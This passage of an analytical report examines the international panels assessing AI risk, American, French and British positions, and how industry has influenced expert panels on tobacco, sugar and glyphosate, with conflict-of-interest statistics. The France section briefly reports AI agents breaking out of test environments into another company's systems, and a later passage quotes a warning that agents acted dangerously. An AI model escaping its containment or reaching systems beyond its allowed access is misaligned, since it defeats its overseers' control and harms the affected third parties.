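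Her complaint that the selection was "nontransparent" is the best of the three. The United States had accepted the procedure in August 2025, but it could hardly have known how little the UN would disclose about the scoring and the nominations. Still, a government worried mainly about secrecy could have supported the panel and pressed for the missing records. Britain similarly welcomed the panel and asked its members to publish their procedures.

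The American position has since hardened. At the New Delhi summit a week after the vote, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). But around the same time his government reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, which suggests that it objects more to universal bodies than to cooperation.

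### France: a shift without a new president

France has had at least four prime ministers since the start of 2024, but Emmanuel Macron has been president throughout. As host of the AI Action Summit in Paris, he promoted French AI companies, and discussions of risk and international governance moved to side rooms. An opinion writer in The Straits Times blamed this mainly on American pressure. That can only be part of the explanation, since France had chosen the summit's name and planned much of its agenda before Trump returned to office.

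In September 2026 France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, French diplomats argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get, which would bring it within the Council's remit.

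Between the two meetings, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and into another company's systems. Incidents like this probably explain the change in the French and British governments' language better than elections do. The Trump administration had the same news and did not change its position, so a change of government seems to have mattered most in the United States.

### Why the work continued

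Bengio chaired both full editions of the Safety Report, so the project kept its leader through the changes of government in London and Washington. His writers worked for Mila, so no minister had to rehire them after an election. Relying on one respected person is also a risk, because he has no obvious successor.

The Safety Report also had other backers. Australia had not filled its seat on the Expert Advisory Panel as of July 2025, but it later sent Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the findings to Australians on its page *International AI safety report 2026*. Such support adds to the report's credibility but does not fund staff salaries.

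The United States is not known to have paid for the Safety Report either, so its departure left no known gap in the budget. The episode therefore shows only that the report could continue after losing an important endorser. The report has never had to continue without Britain, which paid the writers and supplied the office. The IPCC faced a harder test when its largest donor left.

The UN Panel's mandate protects it. Its members' terms run until 11 February 2029, three weeks after the next American presidential inauguration, and resolution 79/325 gives no government the power to dismiss them. But the panel depends on UN staff, and American funding cuts have hit the UN hard. The United States could weaken the panel through cuts that do not mention it.

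### Dates that will test this

**The Secretary-General.** António Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and as of 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31 deadline nears* (2026) reports that Rebeca Grynspan, the UN's trade chief, led the tenth straw poll on 30 November, with 11 of 15 members encouraging her. Two of the four that discouraged her were permanent members, and either could veto her. Some diplomats speculate that one of the UN's under-secretaries-general could act as caretaker if the Council doesn't choose in time.

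The next Secretary-General can't remove the panel's members, but will control the office that coordinates its secretariat and will recommend the next list of 40 members. The United States can veto any candidate for Secretary-General. The Security Council's ballots are secret, and there is no sign that any country is basing its vote on AI policy. A caretaker Secretary-General would probably keep existing arrangements, though donors might hesitate to make new promises to someone who may leave in months.

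Britain was meant to host the Safety Report only temporarily, but nobody had announced a permanent home by early December, and Bengio's last documented term as chair ended in March. The first two editions each appeared shortly before a February summit, so a third would be due around February 2027 if the pattern holds. Britain's G20 presidency is a good opportunity for it to find partners, but the G20 includes the United States. Moving the report to the UN would give it more members and a firmer mandate, but would make the two panels even less independent of each other.

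**The 2027 review.** The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York alongside a UN science forum that usually meets in May, so the panel may have to finish its second report about two months earlier in the year than its first. The Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, will include a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, states may use that review to decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the panel and the Dialogue.

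The text says "may", and no clause closes the panel if states do nothing, so it would probably continue. To abolish it, opponents would need at least a majority in the Assembly, where the United States has one vote and no veto. On the February 2026 numbers, they would fall far short of that.

Changes to the panel's terms are a more realistic danger, and some could come from its supporters. The developing countries that wanted states to guide its administration could ask again, and governments that prefer consensus might give up some of its independence to avoid a dispute over renewal. Delegates raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. This level of interest makes it harder to let the panel lapse, but it also gives more governments a reason to want a say in what the panel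 writes.

### Support and self-censorship

Although votes, contracts and speeches show fairly well which governments support an assessment, they give very little evidence of whether its authors have softened their findings to keep that support.

The 2026 Safety Report dropped bias and environmental impacts, the clearest change in its content. The timing suggests that government priorities may have influenced the change. A month after the first full edition was published, the institute that hosts the report's secretariat announced that it would not focus on bias. In July 2025 the Trump administration called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main American framework for managing AI risks.

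The writers said they were leaving the wider concerns to the UN Panel. This is plausible, since the General Assembly had created that panel in the meantime and it did go on to cover human rights and the environment. Bengio and his colleagues also wrote that the experts had "full discretion" over the content. But writers who expected trouble over a chapter on bias could have used that discretion to leave it out, and the table of contents would look the same either way. If they did hope to keep American support by leaving it out, they failed.

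Other evidence suggests that the panels have not been timid in general. The second Safety Report found that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, although American officials had seen and commented on drafts. Seven months after the United States voted against its members, the UN Panel published a brief about an American company and said in its press release that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". Two days later, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* said that leading companies' agents had "acted in unacceptably dangerous ways".

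These statements all concern dangerous AI capabilities, which Bengio has spoken about bluntly for years. They don't show whether a panel member withheld criticism on another subject, such as police surveillance. They also came after the United States had withdrawn its support, when it had less leverage. Fear of losing a sponsor should be greatest while the sponsor is still deciding whether to stay, so the best evidence would be the drafts of the Safety Report from late 2025. If its secretariat published them with the American comments, outsiders could search for passages that were softened without any new evidence. Otherwise they would have to rely on the writers' memories, which may be unreliable because people who soften a sentence to avoid a fight often remember doing it to improve the writing.

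## Internal documents: industry and the assessment of health, food and chemicals

Company files were written at the time of the events, mostly by people who didn't expect outsiders to read them, whereas authors who softened a passage may later misremember why. The largest collections come from American lawsuits, in which courts can force a company to hand over its memos and emails. Lawsuits against cigarette makers made millions of pages public in the 1990s. People who blamed their cancer on the weedkiller Roundup sued its developer, Monsanto, and obtained emails that became public in 2017. Researchers can learn from these files what managers wanted from a science panel, whom they paid and which plans they gave up.

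But the files can't show how many companies try to influence panels or how often they succeed, because lawyers sue companies they think have harmed many people, and the lawyers have a strong incentive to publicise the most damaging pages.

### Tobacco companies and the passive smoking study

In 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, then director-general of WHO, had four outside experts search the tobacco files for attempts to influence the organisation. They published their findings in WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000). One of the documents was a plan that Philip Morris executives drew up in Boca Raton, Florida, in November 1988. The executives listed 26 threats to the industry, with WHO's tobacco programme first. Philip Morris admitted that the meeting took place but denied that it was meant to undermine WHO, according to Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco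 firms in battle against smoking*. The denial is hard to believe, since the executives wanted to "contain, neutralise and reorient" WHO's work.

The best-documented campaign was against IARC, WHO's cancer agency. In 1988 its researchers began a study of whether second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers. Philip Morris managers feared that European governments would use the results to justify smoking bans. In 1993 they set out to delay the study or its release, affect the wording of its conclusions, make it less useful to regulators, and limit its effect on opinion and policy. *Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's second-hand smoke* (Ong and Glantz, 2000) reports that the company planned to spend $2 million in one year and up to $4 million on research. The IARC study cost about $2 million over ten years.

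The managers first considered persuading IARC's funders, then 16 governments, to change the agency's priorities. After examining its sources of income, they judged the possibility of influence "extremely limited" and dropped the idea. This is rare direct evidence that funding from many governments can protect a scientific body from a company.

The tobacco companies had more success in gathering information. Consultants talked to the IARC researchers, often without mentioning who paid them. The researchers knew Giuseppe Lojacono, for example, as a former professor of public health, and in 1994 he passed an early result from Portugal to Philip Morris. The companies also used the Center for Indoor Air Research, an apparently independent body that they had created. Its representative visited IARC without at first revealing where its money came from. One IARC collaborator did a study for the center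 after he had finished collecting his data for IARC.

The companies also paid for their own research, including 15 studies of how much smoke non-smokers inhale in cities around the world. They promoted a code of good practice for epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, and wanted it to include a rule that scientists should ignore any risk less than double the normal one. Under that rule, scientists would have dismissed nearly all the research on passive smoking. The companies gave up on the code, partly because epidemiologists would not have accepted such a rule and partly because better studies might have hurt the industry.

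Some of what the consultants reported was probably untrue, and selling inside information gave them a reason to invent it. Paolo Boffetta, who coordinated the IARC study, told the WHO experts that many of the reports looked exaggerated or invented. One described a meeting of IARC researchers in Geneva in May 1994 that, according to Boffetta, never took place.

The campaign did not change the study. *Multicenter case-control study of exposure to environmental tobacco smoke and lung cancer* (Boffetta, Agudo et al., 1998) compared 650 lung cancer patients with 1,542 controls in seven European countries. None of them had smoked more than 400 cigarettes in their lives. People who had lived with a smoking spouse had 16% higher odds of lung cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% lower to 44% higher. People exposed to smoke at work had 17% higher odds, with a similar interval. The data were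 therefore consistent with either a moderate increase in risk or no increase.

Before the full paper came out, British American Tobacco told the press that the risk was either non-existent or too small to measure. The Sunday Telegraph then reported that passive smoking doesn't cause cancer. WHO replied the next day that it does. The newspaper was wrong, because a study that can't rule out zero risk hasn't shown that the risk is zero. WHO was right, but it needed the earlier studies with similar results to support such a firm statement. In 2002 an IARC working group reviewed the evidence as a whole and classified passive smoking as carcinogenic, an outcome the companies had hoped to prevent.

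IARC had made the distortion easier by publishing a brief summary of the results months before the full paper, with no explanation and without warning WHO's tobacco staff. As a result, reporters who called WHO could not get a useful answer.

### A paid adviser at the pesticide meeting

The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues, an expert panel run by WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), sets safe intake levels for pesticides. Its members review existing research, so its work is closer to that of the AI panels than IARC's study was. In the early 1990s the tobacco industry had a consultant at the Joint Meeting.

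Tobacco growers relied on a group of fungicides that break down into ETU, a chemical that causes cancer in laboratory animals. CORESTA, an industry research body, hired Gaston Vettorazzi, who had once run WHO's pesticide work, to help keep the fungicides on the market. He wrote safety reviews, which tobacco company scientists edited. In January 1992 CORESTA's board let him send them to the panel under another organisation's name. WHO then asked him to serve as a temporary adviser, and over two years CORESTA paid him nearly $100,000 for his work there. John Herrman, the WHO official in charge, did not know about the payments. Money was so short that WHO had nearly cancelled a meeting, and Herrman admitted taking help wherever he could find it.

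In November 1993 the panel set a safe level for ETU. Its conclusions agreed with Vettorazzi's reviews but not with those of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Herrman said that Vettorazzi was one of 15 to 20 scientists at the meeting and not one of the decision-makers. An EPA scientist who took part also thought Vettorazzi had made no difference. These are good reasons to doubt that he changed the result, but the WHO experts could not determine whether he had, because nobody had kept minutes and the drafts of the main paper were unavailable.

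They recommended detailed minutes for such meetings and wanted advisers to list all significant financial interests, not only conflicts of interest. Twenty-five years later, members of the UN Panel on AI have to disclose only conflicts of interest.

### Sugar and the threat to WHO's budget

In April 2003 WHO and the FAO published a report on diet and chronic disease in which 30 experts from 20 countries recommended that people get no more than 10% of their energy from added sugars. The Sugar Association, an American trade group, wrote to Brundtland that it would ask Congress to challenge the $406 million US contribution to WHO, according to CBS News' *Sugar Lobbyists Sour On Study*. The association also wanted her to cancel the launch, and with six other food industry groups it asked the US health secretary to get the report withdrawn, according to Mail & Guardian's *Sugar industry threatens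 to scupper WHO* (2003).

These letters are a different kind of evidence from the tobacco files. The industry wrote them for the recipients to read, so they show what it demanded but not what its managers privately thought of the science.

The association's first main argument was that people could safely get up to a quarter of their energy from sugar. It cited a report by the US Institute of Medicine, whose president replied that the association had misread it. Its second was that an economic analysis should come first, because 165 of WHO's 192 member states produced sugar. The experts' task was to assess what sugar does to health, though an economic analysis would be a sensible thing to ask of a government planning a sugar tax.

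WHO did not change the recommendation. Pekka Puska, one of its directors, said that calling a report unscientific was "standard procedure" when large commercial interests were at stake, according to *Nutritionists unimpressed by sugar lobby's outcry* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2003). Philip James, who wrote WHO's previous diet report in 1990, recalled that forty ambassadors had asked WHO to withdraw it.

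The industry had more success when governments had to turn the report into a strategy. *US government rejects WHO's attempts to improve diet* (Dyer, 2004) describes a letter, leaked in January 2004, in which an American health official rejected the report's case. *United States wins more time to lobby against WHO diet plan*, published in the BMJ, reports that Kaare Norum, an adviser to WHO, accused the American government of putting young people's health at risk because of its links to business. The strategy that member states adopted that May recommended limiting sugar but left out the 10% figure. Other sugar-producing countries had also objected, so industry lobbying was not the only reason for the omission.

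WHO revised its sugar guideline in 2015 and kept the 10% limit. *Textual analysis of sugar industry influence*, a 2016 study, compared the draft and final texts with submissions from industry and health groups. The final text was only slightly closer to the industry's position, because it described the quality of the evidence as "low" more often. That description may have been accurate. Comparing texts can show that wording moved towards a lobby's position, but not whether the change was justified.

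### The International Life Sciences Institute

Companies can also reach panels through an organisation that looks scientific and sometimes does useful science. Coca-Cola, Pepsi-Cola, General Foods, Kraft and Procter & Gamble founded the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) in 1978. ILSI describes itself as a non-profit that brings together scientists from universities, governments and industry. It discloses that companies fund it, and its managers have argued that input from all three groups keeps its work balanced.

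WHO staff found references to the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) in tobacco industry files. The BMJ's *WHO says tobacco industry "used" institute to undermine its policies* reported that Philip Morris paid ILSI $40,000 in 1993 for "services rendered", and that a representative of another cigarette maker, R.J. Reynolds, sat on one of its scientific committees. It also reported that more than 700 documents in the files mentioned ILSI's conferences, publications and messages. That number suggests closer ties than the payment and committee seat alone, which could be ordinary business for an industry-funded institute. ILSI denied trying to undermine WHO's tobacco work.

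Researchers later used freedom of information requests to obtain emails written by Alex Malaspina, ILSI's founder and a former Coca-Cola executive. *Pushing partnerships*, a 2020 paper, quotes emails suggesting that ILSI regularly lobbied international leaders before he retired in 2001. He proposed a similar approach again. The emails are strong evidence of how Malaspina saw the institute, but weaker evidence of how it operated after he stopped running it.

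In January 2006, WHO's executive board kept WHO's official relations with ILSI, so the institute could still attend and speak at governing meetings without a vote, Lougheed (2006) reported in *Policy*. Campaigners presented the same decision as a victory because the board had barred ILSI from work on setting health standards, according to NRDC's *Industry Association Barred from Influencing International Health Standards* (2006). Both accounts are accurate. The compromise seems sensible, because ILSI could still speak in public but was kept out of the work where its financial interest mattered most.

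### Glyphosate: the charges against Monsanto

In March 2015 an IARC working group of 17 experts classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They found limited evidence of cancer in people and stronger evidence in animals. Monsanto's managers had expected a bad result, and in February they had written a plan that included orchestrating an outcry over the decision.

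In the most damaging email, a Monsanto executive suggested saving money on a new paper by having company staff write it, while outside scientists would "just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled a 2000 review of glyphosate's safety this way, which was published under the names of Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

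Other researchers had cited that review 614 times. The email became public in 2017, but scientists and officials went on citing the paper without mentioning the email. In July 2025 two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, asked the journal to retract the paper. Its co-editor, Martin van den Berg, retracted it within months and said that nobody had complained to him directly before. He objected that the paper had hidden authors and that it relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed.

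Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the authors had thanked Monsanto's scientists in the acknowledgements. But the authors thanked them for "discussions" and help with exposure assessments, and a reader would not guess from this that they had written parts of the paper. More than 20 scientists from universities, consulting firms and companies argued in 2026 that the journal should reverse the retraction (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*).

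The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer, since a ghostwritten paper can still reach the right conclusion. An EPA spokesman said that the agency had reviewed more than 6,000 studies and would not rely on the retracted paper in its new assessment, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). It is more worrying for a science panel that its members could have checked everyone's declarations of interest and still relied on this paper. They would have done better to have the named authors state who drafted the few studies that mattered most.

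A May 2016 meeting of the WHO and FAO pesticide panel concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through people's diet. The Guardian reported that the meeting's chairman, Alan Boobis, was vice-president of ILSI Europe, and that his co-chair, Angelo Moretto, also held a post at ILSI. In 2012 ILSI had received $500,000 from Monsanto and slightly more from CropLife, the pesticide makers' association. Boobis answered that ILSI did not pay him, but he helped to lead an organisation that depended on money from the company whose product he was assessing.

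### Glyphosate: the charges against IARC

Monsanto's lawyers used the same lawsuits to question IARC's independence. Christopher Portier, an American statistician, had attended the 2015 meeting as an invited specialist. Within about ten days of the classification he signed a contract with a law firm that was preparing cases for people who blamed Roundup for their cancer. By 2017 he had received about $160,000 from lawyers for such work. He also campaigned publicly for European regulators to accept IARC's view.

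Portier said the money had not influenced him, and the contract came after the meeting. As an invited specialist, he had no vote. But he could argue in the discussions, and an expert who expects a classification to lead to lawsuits may also expect to be hired for them. IARC's critics were right that his later work should make readers more cautious about what he wrote on glyphosate, but they had much less reason to conclude that he had determined how 17 other people voted.

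The lawsuits also produced a better criticism of IARC. Reuters reported in June 2017 that Aaron Blair, who chaired the IARC meeting, had known of unpublished results from a large American study of farmers and other pesticide users. The results showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at issue in the lawsuits. Blair testified that they would have made the classification less likely, but IARC's rules did not let the working group use unpublished results. The study came out later in 2017.

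IARC's rule excludes secret company studies, so anyone can check the evidence that remains. In this case it also excluded relevant data from a publicly funded study. A panel on AI faces a similar choice about developers' unpublished test results, because no single rule can keep all its evidence open to checking and also admit all the relevant data. One option is to cite unpublished results only if the developer lets outside researchers inspect the data.

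### How honest panels can disagree

The assessments of glyphosate looked contradictory, but the experts had not all asked the same question:

| Body | Question | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, March 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer in people? | Public studies, including some of the products that farmers use | Probably |
| European Food Safety Authority, November 2015 | Can it cause cancer, and how much is safe? | Public and unpublished company studies, mostly of glyphosate itself | Unlikely to be a cancer hazard |
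| WHO and FAO pesticide panel, May 2016 | Is it a danger in food? | Public and unpublished company studies | Unlikely to pose a cancer risk through diet |

IARC classifies hazards, but risk also depends on exposure. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 people normally get a certain cancer, and spraying a chemical for decades raises this to 28. The chemical is a hazard because it causes eight extra cases per 1,000 sprayers. If people who eat the crop take in a thousandth of the sprayers' dose and the effect shrinks in proportion, they have eight extra cases per million. IARC would classify the chemical as carcinogenic, and a food panel could reasonably call the risk from diet negligible.

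This explains the difference between IARC and the pesticide panel quite well, but not the difference between IARC and the European regulators, who also assessed the hazard. The regulators had studies that IARC did not use, gave less weight to some of the animal tumours, and looked mainly at the pure chemical. Scientists with no ties to either side could have made either set of choices. To show bias, a critic therefore has to show that a panel departed from its usual methods, not just that it reached an unusual conclusion.

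AI assessments also mix hazard and risk. If researchers in a laboratory test get a model to help design a weapon, they have shown a hazard. To estimate the risk, a panel would also need to know how many people would try this, how well safeguards work and what else an attacker needs. Two AI panels could disagree about the danger because one is assessing hazard and the other risk.

### The rules that followed

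The experts who searched the tobacco files made 58 recommendations. According to WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001), a central one was that WHO should formally check prospective experts and advisers for conflicts of interest.

Governments went further in the tobacco treaty they adopted in 2003. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In their 2008 guidelines, they justified this by citing an irreconcilable conflict between the industry's interests and public health, and recommended meeting companies only when necessary and in the open. The article applies to government policy, not science panels, but it made contact with one industry a reason for suspicion.

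In 2016, WHO's member states adopted wider rules, the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors. WHO may not work with the tobacco or arms industries. It may work with other companies after checking them for conflicts of interest, and it publishes information about its partners in a register. Staff must treat a non-profit as a company if companies influence it strongly enough, a rule aimed at organisations set up like ILSI.

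In June 2025 governments founded a UN science panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, which has a plenary of member governments like the IPCC's. The UN Environment Assembly had asked in 2022 for procedures that would address conflicts of interest and protect companies' commercial secrets. Those aims can clash, since a company can call a safety test a secret. The governments founded the panel before finishing its conflict-of-interest policy, which they left to the plenary. They had begun work on a detailed policy, whereas the General Assembly gave the UN Panel on AI a single paragraph on conflicts of interest two months later.

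WHO's 2016 framework would suit AI best of these rules. Puska rejected the comparison between the sugar and tobacco industries, arguing that people need food but nobody needs tobacco. AI models, like food, have good uses, and a panel that refused all contact with developers would lose access to most of the test results. But a panel could still apply the framework's rule on non-profits by treating a research group that gets most of its money from one developer as part of that developer.

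No published file shows an AI company running a campaign like Philip Morris's against either AI panel. This is weak evidence that none has, because the tobacco campaign stayed hidden for years until courts opened the files. The tobacco files also do not show how AI companies would behave. Cigarette makers denied for decades that their product was dangerous, whereas several AI developers have warned publicly about theirs. An AI company that wanted to influence a panel might therefore try to steer the panel towards some dangers and away from others, which would be harder to recognise in a memo than an order to delay a study.

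## Statistical studies: whether money goes with conclusions

Even if no document records a company's influence, it could show up as a difference between the conclusions of authors with ties to the company and those of authors without them. Researchers in medicine and nutrition have looked for such differences since the 1990s. They have usually found them, but have had much more trouble explaining them.

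### Review articles

Someone who writes a review article does almost the same job as a science panel. In a 1998 article in the medical journal JAMA, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Thirty-one had authors with ties to the tobacco industry, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) reached that conclusion. Differences in the quality of the reviews didn't explain the gap.

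Reviews with tobacco industry ties were about seven times as likely as other reviews to conclude "not harmful" (94% against 13%), but Barnes and Bero's main figure was an odds ratio of 88. Odds compare the number of reviews that said "not harmful" with the number that didn't, which was 29 to 2 for reviews with ties and 10 to 65 for the rest. The ratio of these odds becomes very large when a group is nearly unanimous, so the percentages are easier to interpret. The study can't show whether the ties changed anyone's mind, and its results may not apply to other industries, since few have tried as hard as tobacco to influence research.

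*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) made a similar comparison for sugary drinks and weight gain. It covered 17 reviews with 18 conclusions, which two researchers classified without knowing who had paid for each review. Five of the six conclusions (83%) from authors with ties to food companies were that the evidence did not establish a link, compared with two of the 12 (17%) from authors without such ties. The resulting ratio of five is very uncertain because there were so few reviews (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 19). Reversing a single conclusion from authors without ties would change the ratio to 3.3 or 10, depending on which conclusion was reversed.

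The one tied review that found a link had money from the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which presumably had less financial interest in cola sales. In most of the others, the reviewers called the evidence inconclusive rather than calling the drinks harmless. That conclusion protects a product nearly as well and is harder to prove wrong. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues considered whether the independent reviewers were the biased ones, but thought this less likely, partly because the two largest and best trials in children also pointed to harm.

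Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks are a useful check because some of their funders had an interest in unfavourable conclusions. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* covered 31 of them. All four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies had favourable conclusions, as did 15 of the 23 without industry sponsors. All four funded by competing industries had unfavourable ones. Greater caution among industry-funded reviewers does not easily explain this pattern, since the two sets of funders got opposite answers. Reviewers' own ties to food companies also went with their conclusions. According to *Correction* (2020), in which Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero fixed a misprint in this comparison, 18 of 22 reviews with such ties were favourable, against one of nine without.

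*Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) separately examined the numerical results and the conclusions of reviews of drugs and medical devices. Across 411 reviews, those with financial conflicts had favourable conclusions 1.98 times as often as those without. There was no clear difference in the numerical results, though the data on those were thin. If that holds up, the slant enters mostly when reviewers write their conclusions, and someone who checked only a panel's figures would miss it.

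### Committees and guidelines

A panel also has to agree on a text or take a vote, which can dilute one member's bias or spread it. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, pooled studies that compared documents by authors with and without financial conflicts. According to a summary of the journal version, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, which used 21 studies, documents by authors with conflicts favoured a drug or device 1.26 times as often as documents by authors without them. If 50 of every 100 documents by authors without conflicts were favourable, about 63 of every 100 by authors with conflicts would be, with a plausible range from 55 to 72.

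That average covers several kinds of document, and the evidence on each is weaker. For guidelines alone the ratio is also 1.26, but *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives a range of 0.93 to 1.69, so conflicted groups might be slightly less favourable. Nejstgaard and colleagues warned that other differences between the groups could explain the link. They also couldn't tell whether non-financial interests affect recommendations. That gap is serious for AI, where experts have reputations and causes to protect as well as incomes.

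The most detailed evidence on individual panel members comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drug approvals. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. On average, members had a 52% chance of voting for the company that made the drug, according to The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014). The chance was 63% for members with ties to that company alone, or about one extra vote on a committee of ten. It was 84% for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone.

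*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) found that members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Those who had received honoraria from both sides were even less likely to favour the company. One possible explanation is that an expert who advises three rivals gains little when one of them wins. Another is that firms compete to hire the most respected experts, who may be harder to sway. The votes can't show which explanation is right.

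A researcher with grants from Google, Meta and OpenAI may still have a conflict of interest on an AI panel, because a finding that safeguards are failing at every large developer could cost all three companies money. Ties to competitors can cancel out on the FDA's committees because those committees judge one company's product at a time.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, also studied FDA drug committees but disagreed with Pham-Kanter. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found a weak link with votes for approval, but with a broader definition the link was negative. They found stronger evidence that votes depended on members' expertise. They also reported that after Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and members voted for approval more often. Better drugs may have reached the committees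 in those years, so the exclusion may not have caused the increase. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that banning company ties would make an AI panel tougher on companies.

Expertise and financial ties are hard to separate because companies want to hire experts. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy the FDA paid to study its committees, found that members with more expertise were more likely to have needed a waiver for a financial conflict of interest.

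### The trials underneath

The studies that a panel reads can be slanted too. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), the latest version of the main review of this problem, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would have favourable results and about 67 would have favourable conclusions.

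The sponsored trials were no worse on the usual checks of method, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, so a panel that graded them for quality would not have removed the slant. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), sponsors can influence a trial in ways such grades may not capture, including how researchers frame the question and which results they report. For example, a company might test its new painkiller against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats ibuprofen.

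*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that the pattern has persisted. Among heavily cited trials from those years, 92% of those funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those funded partly by industry.

These studies are less independent of one another than they look, because Bero co-wrote four of those described so far and Andreas Lundh co-wrote three. Researchers who specialize in conflicts of interest probably expect to find that these conflicts matter, although Pham-Kanter, who worked separately, also found a link.

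### Three explanations for the same numbers

Money may change people's judgement. Companies may also fund people who already agree with them, or pay for research on questions to which they expect a welcome answer.

The second explanation can produce a large gap without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 scientists study a drug, and 60 of them think it works. The manufacturer hires 20 of those 60 as consultants. All 20 consultants favour the drug, but only 40 of the other 80 scientists do, so consultants are twice as likely to favour it. Tobacco companies' lawyers did look for academics who were already sympathetic, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares tobacco and technology companies.

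A panel that appointed ten of the consultants would lean towards the drug whether the fees had changed their judgement or the company had picked people who already favoured it, so ties matter in both cases. The remedy depends on the explanation. If fees alter judgement, the panel could require members to give them up. But if the company picked its allies, they would hold the same views without the fees, and the panel would need to recruit people who disagree with them.

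Some comparisons rule out more of these explanations than others:

| Comparison | Could different questions explain the gap? | Could companies' choice of people explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with and without a sponsor | Yes | Yes |
| Reviews of the same subject | Partly | Yes |
| Votes on the same drug at the same meeting | No | Yes |
| The same people before and after a payment | Only if their work changed too | Much less easily |
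| Payments assigned at random | No | No |

Hansen and colleagues found two studies that compared closely matched reviews, and authors with conflicts of interest still drew more favourable conclusions. The whole gap is therefore unlikely to come from differences in the questions reviewed. There is less evidence against selection, the possibility that people who already favour a product are more likely to have ties to its maker. In one study that The New York Times described, researchers followed doctors who went to two all-expenses-paid symposia on new drugs. Most of the doctors said the trips wouldn't influence them, but their prescriptions of those drugs nearly tripled, far more than the national increase. This suggests that the trips changed their behaviour, though the doctors also heard talks about the drugs and may have gone because they were already interested.

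### Ties between AI researchers and companies

Studies of the AI field have mostly counted researchers' financial ties without testing whether those ties are associated with their conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among those whose funding they could establish, 77 of 149 (52%) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%). Including past jobs, internships and student funding raised it to 32 of 33 (97%).

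The 97% figure leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose ties the study couldn't establish, so the true share could be anywhere from 65% to 98%. The study also counts a summer internship from ten years ago the same as a current grant. All four universities are rich and close to the industry. The study didn't compare what professors with and without ties had written.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had grown from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study of about 49,800 conference papers up to 2022, found that papers funded by big technology companies received more citations. Assessment writers who start from the most cited papers will therefore read more company-funded work than if they sampled at random.

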